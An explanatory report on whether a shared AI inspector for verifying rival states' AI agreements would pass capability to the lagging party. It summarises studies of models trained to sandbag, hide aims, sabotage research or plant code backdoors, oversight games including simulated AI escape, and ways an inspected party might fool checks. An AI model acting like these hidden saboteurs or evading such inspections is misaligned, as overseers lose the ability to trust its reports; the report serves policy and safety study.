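# Capability transfer to a lagging rival through a shared AI inspector

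## What a shared AI inspector is and where the problem lies

A shared AI inspector is a single AI system that two rivals, such as states or companies, both rely on to test each other's AI models, data or code and report whether each is keeping an agreement. As of late November 2026, no government or company has announced that it runs one. The main difficulty is that the rival with the weaker AI may gain some of the stronger rival's capability, possibly from the inspector itself. Researchers have written little about this problem.

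The idea comes from work on verification, meaning ways to check that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. A state has little reason to hold back its own AI if it cannot tell whether others are holding back too. Self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Outside checks are difficult, however, because competing states and companies limit what they are willing to reveal, as an article in Lawfare describes. The main source here for a detailed account of how checks might still work is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

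### One imagined inspection

Suppose two states have agreed that neither will release a large new model widely until tests show that it would not seriously help someone make a biological weapon. One state, the leader, has more capable AI systems than the other, the lagging party. The lead is the gap between the leader's best system and the best system the lagging party can already run, measured in months or in points on a capability index. The leader has just finished a new model and must submit it for inspection.

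In the scheme that Baker and colleagues set out, the leader first makes a declaration covering the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run and alter it), the data from training and use, and the training code. This duty applies only to projects that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. The leader loads the material into a trusted cluster instead of sending it to its rival. The cluster is a set of computers that both parties have checked and secured, and much data may enter it but little may leave.

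Inside the cluster, the inspector asks the model questions that a would-be weapon maker might ask, and the model declines to answer. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse, which a little more training could undo. So the inspector retrains a copy of the model to stop refusing, and asks again. It searches the declared data for genetic sequences that the agreement prohibits, finds an odd gap in the records, and writes a new test to check whether the model has learned what the missing files would have taught it. After some days, it issues a verdict, which may be as little as a single pass or fail. The verdict leaves the cluster, and the operators erase the inspector's memory of everything else.

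A pass here would settle only part of the question of compliance. The leader might have declared a harmless model and be running a different one. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into several jobs:

- confirming that the declared training and use really happened as declared
- confirming that the declared models, data and code have the required properties
- confirming that known data centres are not doing undeclared work
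- confirming that there are no hidden data centres

The imagined inspector checks properties. For the rest, the paper suggests using security features in chips, devices that tap network traffic or measure power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. An AI system could also help analyse the records from these sources, but its ability probably matters most when it is directly examining a strong model that may be hiding something.

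### Hard-coded tests, human auditors and AI auditors

It is not obvious that an AI system should be doing this work at all. Baker and colleagues compare it with two alternatives.

Hard-coded tests are software whose every step of analysis is fixed in advance by programmers. Both parties can read the code before it runs, which is a large advantage between rivals. But the programmers have to anticipate whatever the leader might submit, which is difficult, even if rules about the format of submissions would help. In the inspection above, a hard-coded test could have retrained the model only if someone had planned for a refusal, and it would probably have missed the gap in the records. The paper's technical appendices are nonetheless built around hard-coded tests, on the cautious assumption that neither human nor AI auditors may be available.

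Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but to do so they must see intermediate results, which they will remember. Baker and colleagues treat the amount of information auditors receive as adjustable, from a single yes or no about compliance to as much as the auditors like. Between these extremes, the parties can agree on a fixed allowance, for example enough to learn which parts of a declaration deserve a closer look. A stricter arrangement would physically isolate the auditors, who would have to be volunteers.

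AI auditors are attractive because they seem to avoid both problems. An AI agent can design new tests based on earlier ones, and the operators can wipe its memory afterwards. However, it is unclear when agents will be capable and reliable enough, and deploying them raises logistical and cybersecurity problems. The arguments on both sides are not based on any trial of an AI auditor between rivals.

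The doubt about capability has weakened faster than the doubt about reliability. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recounts how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked the open-source AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents that can do this have considerable technical skill, but the incident also weakens the case for leaving an agent alone with a rival's most valuable files.

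The central problem comes from another difference between the three methods, which is how much a rival could gain by copying the inspector. Wiping an inspector's memory removes what it learned during the inspection, but not the ability it brought with it. A script of hard-coded tests contains little that a rival would want for other purposes, and nobody can copy a human expert's skill onto a disk. But an AI inspector's skill is in its weights, and anyone who obtains the weights can put that skill to other uses.

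### Who builds the inspector, and who holds it

The rivals could avoid sharing by each testing the other's models with its own system. This works well enough for the leader, but the lagging party would be using a weaker system to examine a stronger one, and might reasonably wonder what its inspector had missed. That is the main reason to consider a shared inspector, and there are four candidates to build it.

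If the leader builds the inspector, it will be capable enough, but the lagging party will have trouble trusting it. The leader could train the inspector to overlook particular violations, and the lagging party would struggle to detect such a flaw without studying the weights closely. But studying them on its own machines would give it the inspector itself. Even an honest leader would know its own system's blind spots better than anyone else. Baker and colleagues discuss a general version of this difficulty, in which opening the details of a verification method lets both sides stress-test it but also lets the inspected side work out how to fool it. They tentatively suggest that the parties vet some details in public and keep others confidential.

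If the lagging party builds the inspector, it gains no capability from the inspector's weights, because it already had them. However, the inspector may well be too weak to inspect the leader's model, and the leader has to let its rival's software run next to that model. The leader will want strong assurances that nothing except the verdict gets out.

Building the inspector jointly gives each side some grounds for trusting it. But the two sides' engineers would have to work together, and the leader's engineers would find it hard to build a strong system without giving away know-how about building, training or testing such systems. They could avoid most of that by starting from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, though this again raises the question of whether the model is good enough.

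A third-party inspector is the natural suggestion from arms control, though the history there is mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out multilateral nuclear inspections, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. Baker and colleagues mostly leave institutional design aside, but they think an inspected state may more easily trust a third party's good faith. They also expect a third party to take longer to set up and to lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

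An AI inspector adds another problem, because the third party has to get a strong model from somewhere. Lim and Kok note that the most powerful models come from the United States and China. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin's commentary on the two countries' talks, cites a Stanford count in which American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of nearly $90 million a year, against $15 million for the main federal testing centre in the United States. A neutral body could therefore have the money and staff to run inspections and still need to borrow its AI inspector from one of the parties it inspects.

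Who builds the inspector and who holds it are also separate choices. A model built by the leader exposes far less if it never leaves a trusted cluster than if it runs on the lagging party's own servers.

### The bind

The inspector must be strong enough to catch violations by the leader, whose models are the hardest to test and, in most accounts of the danger, matter most. But an inspector that strong may be more capable than anything the lagging party has. The lagging party may then value it more than the agreement it is supposed to protect.

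Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, and reliably testing its newest model requires an inspector about as capable as its best system from three months ago. A lagging party that obtained a full copy of that inspector would immediately gain five months. It could sign the agreement, take the copy and leave. The leader can foresee this, so it will offer a weaker inspector, whose verdicts the lagging party has good reason to doubt. The floor is the minimum capability a given check needs, and a party's ceiling is the maximum capability it will accept in an inspector. The problem arises when the floor is above any party's ceiling.

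An AI inspector capable of probing a frontier model can probably also write software, do research and help to train other models, so sharing one could pass those capabilities to a rival. Most arms control equipment does not carry this risk. For example, a radiation detector can help to show whether an object is a warhead, but owning one does not bring anyone much closer to building a warhead.

Cryptography solves only part of this problem. In the arrangement that Lawfare outlines, one party runs an agreed piece of code on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right code ran on the right data while seeing only the result. Dong makes a similar claim from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. These methods protect the leader's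 model during the inspection, but they depend on both parties knowing what the agreed code does. If the code is a powerful AI system that the lagging party has never been able to examine, even a perfect proof that it ran doesn't show that it judged honestly.

The leader's fear has some basis in current disputes. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious distillation campaigns. Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the other's ability. China called the accusation groundless. Beijing has also objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A government with that objection might think an agreement would keep it behind the leader, and would then have even more reason to value the inspector above the agreement.

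### Where things stand

The United States and China have no agreement on verifying each other's AI. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, according to the two governments' statements as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House prefers to call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports the term. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the opening session that month, and the two sides set the next one for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

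The closest the talks have come to inspection is Bessent's expectation, quoted in The Straits Times, that the two countries will exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Such an exchange would fall far short of testing each other's models. Trump and Xi also reached an understanding in Shenzhen in November that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

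*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close earlier in 2026 to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models. Models that are already public are much easier to offer to a rival than unreleased weights, training data and code.

Researchers from both sides have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how the two countries could turn broad aims for AI into concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Other work offers plausible examples of each, such as audits by an official body, Dong's cryptographic proofs, and the chip features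 and network taps in the RAND paper. A shared AI inspector would fit most naturally under oversight, although it would need secure infrastructure to run on. Shih and colleagues say the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and they expect that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, and involvement from public authorities and industry.

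## How capable the inspector must be to audit the leader

How capable an inspector must be depends heavily on the check. Some checks hardly need AI at all. Others may need an inspector as capable as the model it examines, and even that might not be enough.

One way to describe the floor is by the workable gap, which is how far the inspector can lag behind the inspected model and still check it reliably. In the earlier example, the workable gap was three months and the lead was eight. If the workable gap had been eight months, the lagging party could have inspected the leader's model with a system it already had, and the leader would not have needed to hand over any capability.

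### Confirming a declared training run

To confirm that a model came from the declared training run, the inspector mostly compares records and repeats calculations. One method that Baker and colleagues discuss is re-running part of the training. In a typical version, the leader saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, together with the data and code it used in between. The inspector picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved weights, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. Power meters in the data centre give an estimate of the total computing done, which the declared work should roughly match.

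The odds of catching a false record depend on how much the inspector re-runs, so improving them would take more chips rather than a more capable inspector. Suppose the leader divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies ten of them. Re-running 100 segments would catch at least one of the ten about 65% of the time, and re-running 300 would do so about 97% of the time.

Chips do not always produce identical results from the same calculation, so the parties would have to agree on how close a match must be. A more serious worry is that the leader could write code and data specifically to fool a partial re-run. Baker and colleagues list tests for this kind of spoofing among the open research problems. Detecting it may require some understanding of what the code is for, but it is unclear how much.

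### Searching data and code

If the agreement bans specific items, such as the genetic sequences of listed pathogens, ordinary software can search for them. The leader can make the search harder by paraphrasing a banned text, encoding it or scattering it across files. The inspector then has to recognise what a passage means. A modest language model can often do this, though probably not when an expert has disguised the passage.

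Code is harder to search than data because a harmful line can look like an ordinary mistake. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied a demanding version of this problem in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced twelve sabotaged versions, each meant to reach a wrong conclusion. Auditors received the full record of one version, including the code and the final report, and tried to determine whether and how it had been sabotaged. Human auditors with AI assistance did little better than chance at detecting sabotage. The best AI auditors probably found more of the planted flaws than the humans did, but still missed most of them.

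Many of these flaws were bad choices of experiment rather than lines of code, so finding them was harder than searching for a banned function. But there was only one saboteur, and a leader determined to cheat could assign a whole team.

Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if one record in a hundred were sabotaged, nearly all the records their human auditors flagged would be false alarms. Rivals who already distrust each other could not sustain an agreement for long with an inspector that raised so many.

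### Measuring a dangerous capability

To show that a model cannot help build a weapon, the inspector has to draw out everything the model can do, because poor performance on a test may only mean that the inspector prompted the model badly.

Two things reduce how capable the inspector must be in the imagined inspection. Retraining a copy of the model to stop refusing is fairly routine, and human experts can write the questions and answers in advance, so the inspector only has to compare the model's answers with theirs. The prepared answers stop helping when the leader's model can do things the experts did not anticipate. If the model proposes a new route to a toxin, the inspector has to judge whether the route would work, and it may be worse at judging than the model is at proposing.

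How the parties prepare the inspector can matter as much as how capable it is. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave auditor models different background material before they tested other models on coding tasks. One behaviour they looked for was reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. For one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when the auditor could read records of the target's past behaviour. A summary of a related benchmark, without any records, produced most of that increase. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase to work from cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

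These tests measured behaviour, not dangerous capabilities, but capability tests would probably have the same difficulty. A leader with a say in the set-up could lower its own score without changing the model or the inspector.

When Slater and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to test whether other models would follow harmful instructions, safeguards flagged many of the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them. An inspector of dangerous capabilities would need to work without such safeguards, so a stolen copy would be more harmful.

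### Finding hidden aims and deliberate underperformance

The hardest check is on a model that may be working against the inspector. The leader could have trained the model to do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, or the model could have aims the leader does not know about. The inspector has no correct answers to compare results against, so it has to guess what the model might be hiding and find a way to confirm the guess, while the model may recognise that it is being tested.

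Sandbagging is hard to expose by questioning alone, because a strong model that imitates a weak one well gives the same answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier exercise in which testers who could only question the models failed to identify the sandbaggers.

No one has directly measured how capable an inspector must be to audit the leader. The nearest evidence comes from games between weaker and stronger models, and from experiments where AI agents audit models in which researchers have planted flaws.

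### Games between a weaker overseer and a stronger model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set language models against each other in four games. In each game an overseer tries to catch or contain an adversary. The researchers recorded how often each model won against each of the others, and used the results to give every model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as adversary. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

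overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O) / 400))

Here O is the overseer's rating and A is the adversary's. If the ratings are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

Skill at a particular game is not the same as general ability, so the researchers measured general ability separately, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They then fitted lines showing how fast each side's game skill rises with general ability, and used them to calculate how often oversight would succeed when the adversary is 400 points ahead in general ability.

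| Game | Overseer's task | Who benefits from greater general ability | Calculated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify one hidden killer among six players through discussion and voting | Both sides, the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | The judge, but hardly the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a short program | Both sides, the adversary much more | 10.0% |
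| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company | The overseer, but hardly the AI | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

All four figures favor the overseer in one respect, because they are calculated for oversight that can proceed in steps, using whatever number of steps works best. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Between rivals, the intermediate models would be more capable than anything the lagging party has, so the leader would have to supply them, and the original problem would return. A single check across the whole gap cannot do better than the best number of steps, because one step was among the options.

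The figure for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic, however. In the games the models actually played, even the strongest adversaries did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers, partly because adversaries often failed to write a working backdoor. Working backdoors by more capable models were no harder to detect than those by less capable ones. A leader's engineers would presumably get the backdoor to work, but the detection result is some reason to think that a weak inspector can still search simple code.

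The games also differ from a real inspection in ways that could make the inspector's job either harder or easier. The adversaries were deceptive because their instructions told them to be, whereas a leader could spend months training a model to get through an inspection. The programs in Backdoor Code were short, and the flaw would often have been obvious to a human reader. Pretending to escape in a story is also very different from escaping. But the overseers had only text to go on, while an inspector in a trusted cluster could examine the weights, retrain copies of the model and repeat a test thousands of times. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most. It is also hard to convert a gap of 400 points on a chatbot leaderboard into months of lead.

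### AI agents that audit models with planted flaws

Auditing experiments are closer to the inspector's job. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and an AI agent that does not know the flaw tries to find it.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, tested an agent from the AI company Anthropic on an auditing game that human teams had already played. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. According to Anthropic, researchers had taught it about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It developed a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Three of four human teams had found this tendency. The agent, which could chat with the target, search its training data and use tools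 that examine its inner workings, found it in 13% of attempts.

Two other agents did better at narrower tasks. One wrote tests for a behaviour the researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looked for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many conversations it flagged.

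Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a more realistic inspection, again at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a human researcher then had two hours to judge them. The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the automated auditor's own report and scores identified only one saboteur. The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations but lost the evidence when summarising thousands of them. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so this was an easy case. Relying on a human to read the conversations would also bring back the problem of what human auditors remember.

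For AuditBench, a larger collection of test cases, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for one country's interests, then trained them not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs.

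AuditBench used the same model for all its auditing, so it cannot show whether a stronger auditor would find more. The best comparison comes from Shenoy and colleagues, who gave their research records to nine AI auditors. More capable auditors generally found more of the planted flaws. This correlation was strong, but capability was less closely correlated with telling sabotaged work from honest work. Nine models are too few to establish a general rule, and the auditors read research records rather than examining another model. Still, this is the clearest sign so far that an inspector's general capability matters.

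### When more runs or better tools can make up for a weaker inspector

A weaker inspector can partly compensate by making more attempts. Bricken and colleagues found that their agent tended to stick to its first idea. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate on the hidden-aim game from 13% to 42%. They had developed the agent on the same game, so the rate might be lower on a new one.

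Shenoy and colleagues found a similar benefit from pooling audits. Two audits by GPT-5.6 Sol together found more than one audit by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's more capable model, provided that someone could tell the correct findings from the wrong ones. But a single Sol audit was already almost as good as a single Astra audit, so the second Sol audit had only a small gap to close. Two Astra audits were slightly better than two Sol audits.

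Better tools can help an inspector without making it more capable. The most useful tool in AuditBench got the target to continue many different fragments of text outside the usual chat format. A model may reveal things there that it has learned to hide in conversation. The tool raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, and the model that wrote the fragments was also Claude Haiku 4.5. But the gains came mostly from models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it. Among models that had learned it from example conversations and then received the more effective of two kinds of training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. A leader that meant to cheat would presumably use the most effective concealment it could find, so the lagging party should not count on tools to greatly reduce how capable the inspector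 must be.

### Different inspectors for the two sides

An inspector can trail the model it inspects by no more than the workable gap, so auditing the lagging party's models requires a less capable inspector than auditing the leader's. With the earlier example of an eight-month lead and a three-month gap, an inspector three months behind the lagging party's best model could inspect that model, and both sides already have systems that good. Inspecting the leader's best model would require an inspector eight months more advanced, and that requirement rises each time the leader builds a stronger model.

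Using one inspector for both sides could therefore mislead them. The parties might test it on the lagging party's models, find that it works well, and then trust it when it approves a leader's model that it isn't capable enough to audit. Similarly, in AuditBench, tools that helped the agent with easy targets often made it less successful with hard ones.

The parties could agree on two inspectors instead. A weak one, possibly built on an open-weight model, would inspect the lagging party's models and give neither side any new capabilities. It would also match records and search for listed items in the leader's models. A strong one would inspect the leader's models only for checks that require an inspector nearly as capable as the model it inspects. The transfer problem would then be limited to those checks, although the two sides would still have to bargain over how capable the strong inspector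 could be.

### The largest workable gap for each check

No one has measured how large a capability gap is workable between real rivals, so the estimates below are inferences from how each method works and from the experiments above.

| Check | Largest workable gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a training run | No practical limit, unless the leader designs the run to fool the check | Matching and re-running need chips more than intelligence |
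| Searching for listed items | No practical limit | Ordinary software can do it |
| Searching for disguised data or code | Unknown; possibly large for short, simple programs | Backdoor Code games by Engels and colleagues; research records of Shenoy and colleagues |
| Measuring a dangerous capability | Possibly large where experts can write the answers in advance; otherwise unknown | No direct measurement |
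| Finding hidden aims or sandbagging | Probably well under 400 rating points, and perhaps zero | Mafia and Wargames results; AuditBench |

The last row includes zero as a possibility because of results from AuditBench. Its targets were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model that is probably less capable than the Claude Haiku 4.5 agent auditing it. Yet on the best-concealed group of targets, the agent's average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2%. If a more capable auditor can miss the hidden behaviour most of the time, an inspector equal to the leader's best model could miss it too.

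## What the lagging party gains by holding or questioning the inspector

The lagging party could gain capability by getting a copy of the inspector's weights, or by asking the inspector questions and training its own model on the answers. The weights are worth much more, but answers are harder to withhold because an inspector has to report something to the parties.

### What the holder of the weights can do

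The parties can agree on what the inspector may be used for, but nothing in the weights enforces the agreement. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it unmonitored on any task, as often as they like.

Many of the restrictions on an AI system are outside its weights. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek measured the effect of one, a separate filter that reviews risky conversations, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on an open-weight reasoning model. On 1,120 questions about sensitive subjects, 8.5% of the model's answers were unsafe with the filter and 25.2% were unsafe without it. Anyone who downloads R1 can run it without the filter.

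Developers also train restrictions into the weights, such as refusing certain requests. The holder can train these away, much as the inspector in the imagined inspection retrained a copy of the leader's model. An inspector that checks for dangerous capabilities would have few such restrictions to begin with.

The lagging party could also use the inspector for AI research. In the imagined inspection, it retrained a model, searched training data and wrote a new test, all of which AI developers do routinely to improve their own models. The lagging party could have many copies work on its next model at once. It is hard to estimate how much sooner that model would arrive, which would depend partly on how many chips were left over for experiments.

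### Why audit skill is also attack skill

To check the leader's code for sabotage, an inspector has to find flaws deliberately hidden in it. Cyberattackers also look for flaws in software, though usually accidental ones. A model that is good at finding one kind is probably good at finding the other.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the attacking side of this skill in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI first gave the model, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve something hidden there. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

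AISI then ran a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

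These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. AISI also did not test the model as an auditor of other models, so the link between attacking networks and auditing models is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. The model found vulnerabilities by itself before exploiting them, and AISI describes AI cyber capabilities as dual use, meaning they can serve attack or defence.

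Governments already worry about rivals merely having access to such models. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the US government restricted the strongest American models partly because it suspected that entities in China could use them against critical American infrastructure. He adds that China's leaders have the same fear about the United States. A shared inspector held by either side would make that fear more reasonable.

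Gaining a few months matters a good deal because AI cyber capability is improving quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, then revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. In the earlier example, a copied inspector moved the lagging party five months ahead, which at the February rate would slightly more than double its cyber capability. Mythos Preview was well above even the February trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

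### What the weights leave out

A party that copies the weights still needs chips to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. An Nvidia H100, a common high-end AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 13 of them, and running it takes more. Any serious AI programme could get that many, but not all could run thousands of copies. Heavy use also takes more computing power than the minimum. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each attempt at its network attack, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A party with few chips would get a weaker attacker, or a slower researcher, than the leader gets from the same weights.

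The holder also lacks the training data. The model may have memorised fragments of it, but the holder can't recover the full dataset from the weights. This makes it difficult to rebuild the model from scratch or to correct a problem that began in the data. However, the holder can use the model to write large amounts of new training material, which may be a good substitute for many purposes.

The most lasting gap is in the training method. Finished weights reveal little about what their developers tried and abandoned. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting answers right, did little for its smaller starting models on competition mathematics but worked well on larger ones. It also tried and abandoned scoring each step of a model's reasoning separately, and a form of search inspired by the Go program AlphaGo. If DeepSeek hadn't published these failures,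 someone with only the weights might have spent months repeating them.

Holding the inspector would probably give the lagging party one large jump in capability, followed by slower help with its own research. The party would not know how to make the leader's next model, but the jump alone may be enough for an attack.

### How distillation works

A party that never gets the weights can still learn from the inspector's answers. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, carried out an unusually small distillation that makes the steps easy to follow:

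1. They collected 59,029 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, from 16 sources.
2. They put each question to a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, and saved both its answer and the reasoning that led to it.
3. They cut the collection to 1,000 examples, mainly by removing badly formatted ones and questions that either of two open-weight models could already answer, then choosing varied questions with long reasoning.
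4. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, to reproduce the saved reasoning and answers one token at a time.

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Here, training the student took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, equivalent to about seven hours on one chip.

The researchers then tested the student on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. It solved eight before training and 15 afterwards. Gemini, the teacher, solved 18, so training on a thousand answers closed seven-tenths of the gap on this test. When the researchers also forced the student to keep reasoning after it would otherwise have stopped, it solved 17. Thirty problems is a small sample, and the gain was smaller on a set of doctoral-level science questions, where the score rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

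It is not obvious what the student learned. Only 53.6% of the answers it trained on were correct, according to the researchers' automated grader. The researchers accepted the errors because they wanted to capture the reasoning process more than the solutions. The student probably already knew most of the mathematics and learned to work through a problem at greater length. If so, distillation on this scale would do little for a party whose own models are poor, but would considerably help one that is only some months behind.

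The choice of questions mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 or so examples was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000, which brought the student to 50% on AIME. When the 1,000 were selected at random, or by only one of the researchers' criteria, the student scored between 27% and 37%. Limiting how many questions the lagging party may ask would therefore help less than one might expect. The researchers collected all the answers before choosing, but a party with a small allowance could do much of the filtering first, because it can run its own models to find the questions they get wrong.

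### How much distillation adds

A student model that improves after distillation might have improved just as much by other means. The fairest comparison is with a model of the same size trained on problems with reinforcement learning and no teacher.

In January 2025, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning. It trained several open-weight models on 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1, and separately trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8%, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 47.0%. DeepSeek concluded that for small models, distillation was more effective and took less compute.

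Later results are less one-sided. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) sets DeepSeek's comparison beside one from the French company Mistral, where the distilled model's advantage was much smaller. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model other researchers had trained with DAPO, a newer form of reinforcement learning, did slightly better than DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model.

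| Comparison | Average score with distillation | Average score with reinforcement learning alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | 71.55 | 58.45 | *Scale or Reason?* |
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 60.71 | 58.91 | *Scale or Reason?* |
| DeepSeek's distilled model against DAPO, 32 billion parameters | 91.4 | 93.6 | *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* |

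The last row uses easier mathematics tests, on which both models score above 90%, so a teacher has little room to raise the scores. Still, a lagging party that is good at reinforcement learning may gain less from a teacher than DeepSeek's first result suggests. It could also combine the two methods, since DeepSeek notes that adding reinforcement learning to its distilled models could improve them substantially.

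All of these students are small by current standards, and the tests mostly cover mathematics and code problems with answers that are easy to check. It is less clear whether distillation would work as well for an inspector's patient, open-ended work. DeepSeek also thought that advances at the frontier might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning. The results therefore suggest that distillation is more likely to help a lagging party catch up with its rival than overtake it.

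### The accusations of 2026

The alleged distillation between rivals is on a far larger scale than the experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
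| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool and computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use and coordinating several tools or agents |

An inspector would need many of these skills, especially coding, tool use and grading. The companies would also have wanted the newest model available. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the alleged MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A shared inspector would be similarly attractive if the parties upgraded it each time the leader advanced.

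In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy chief, accused mostly China-based actors of extracting capabilities from American models, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a more detailed accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

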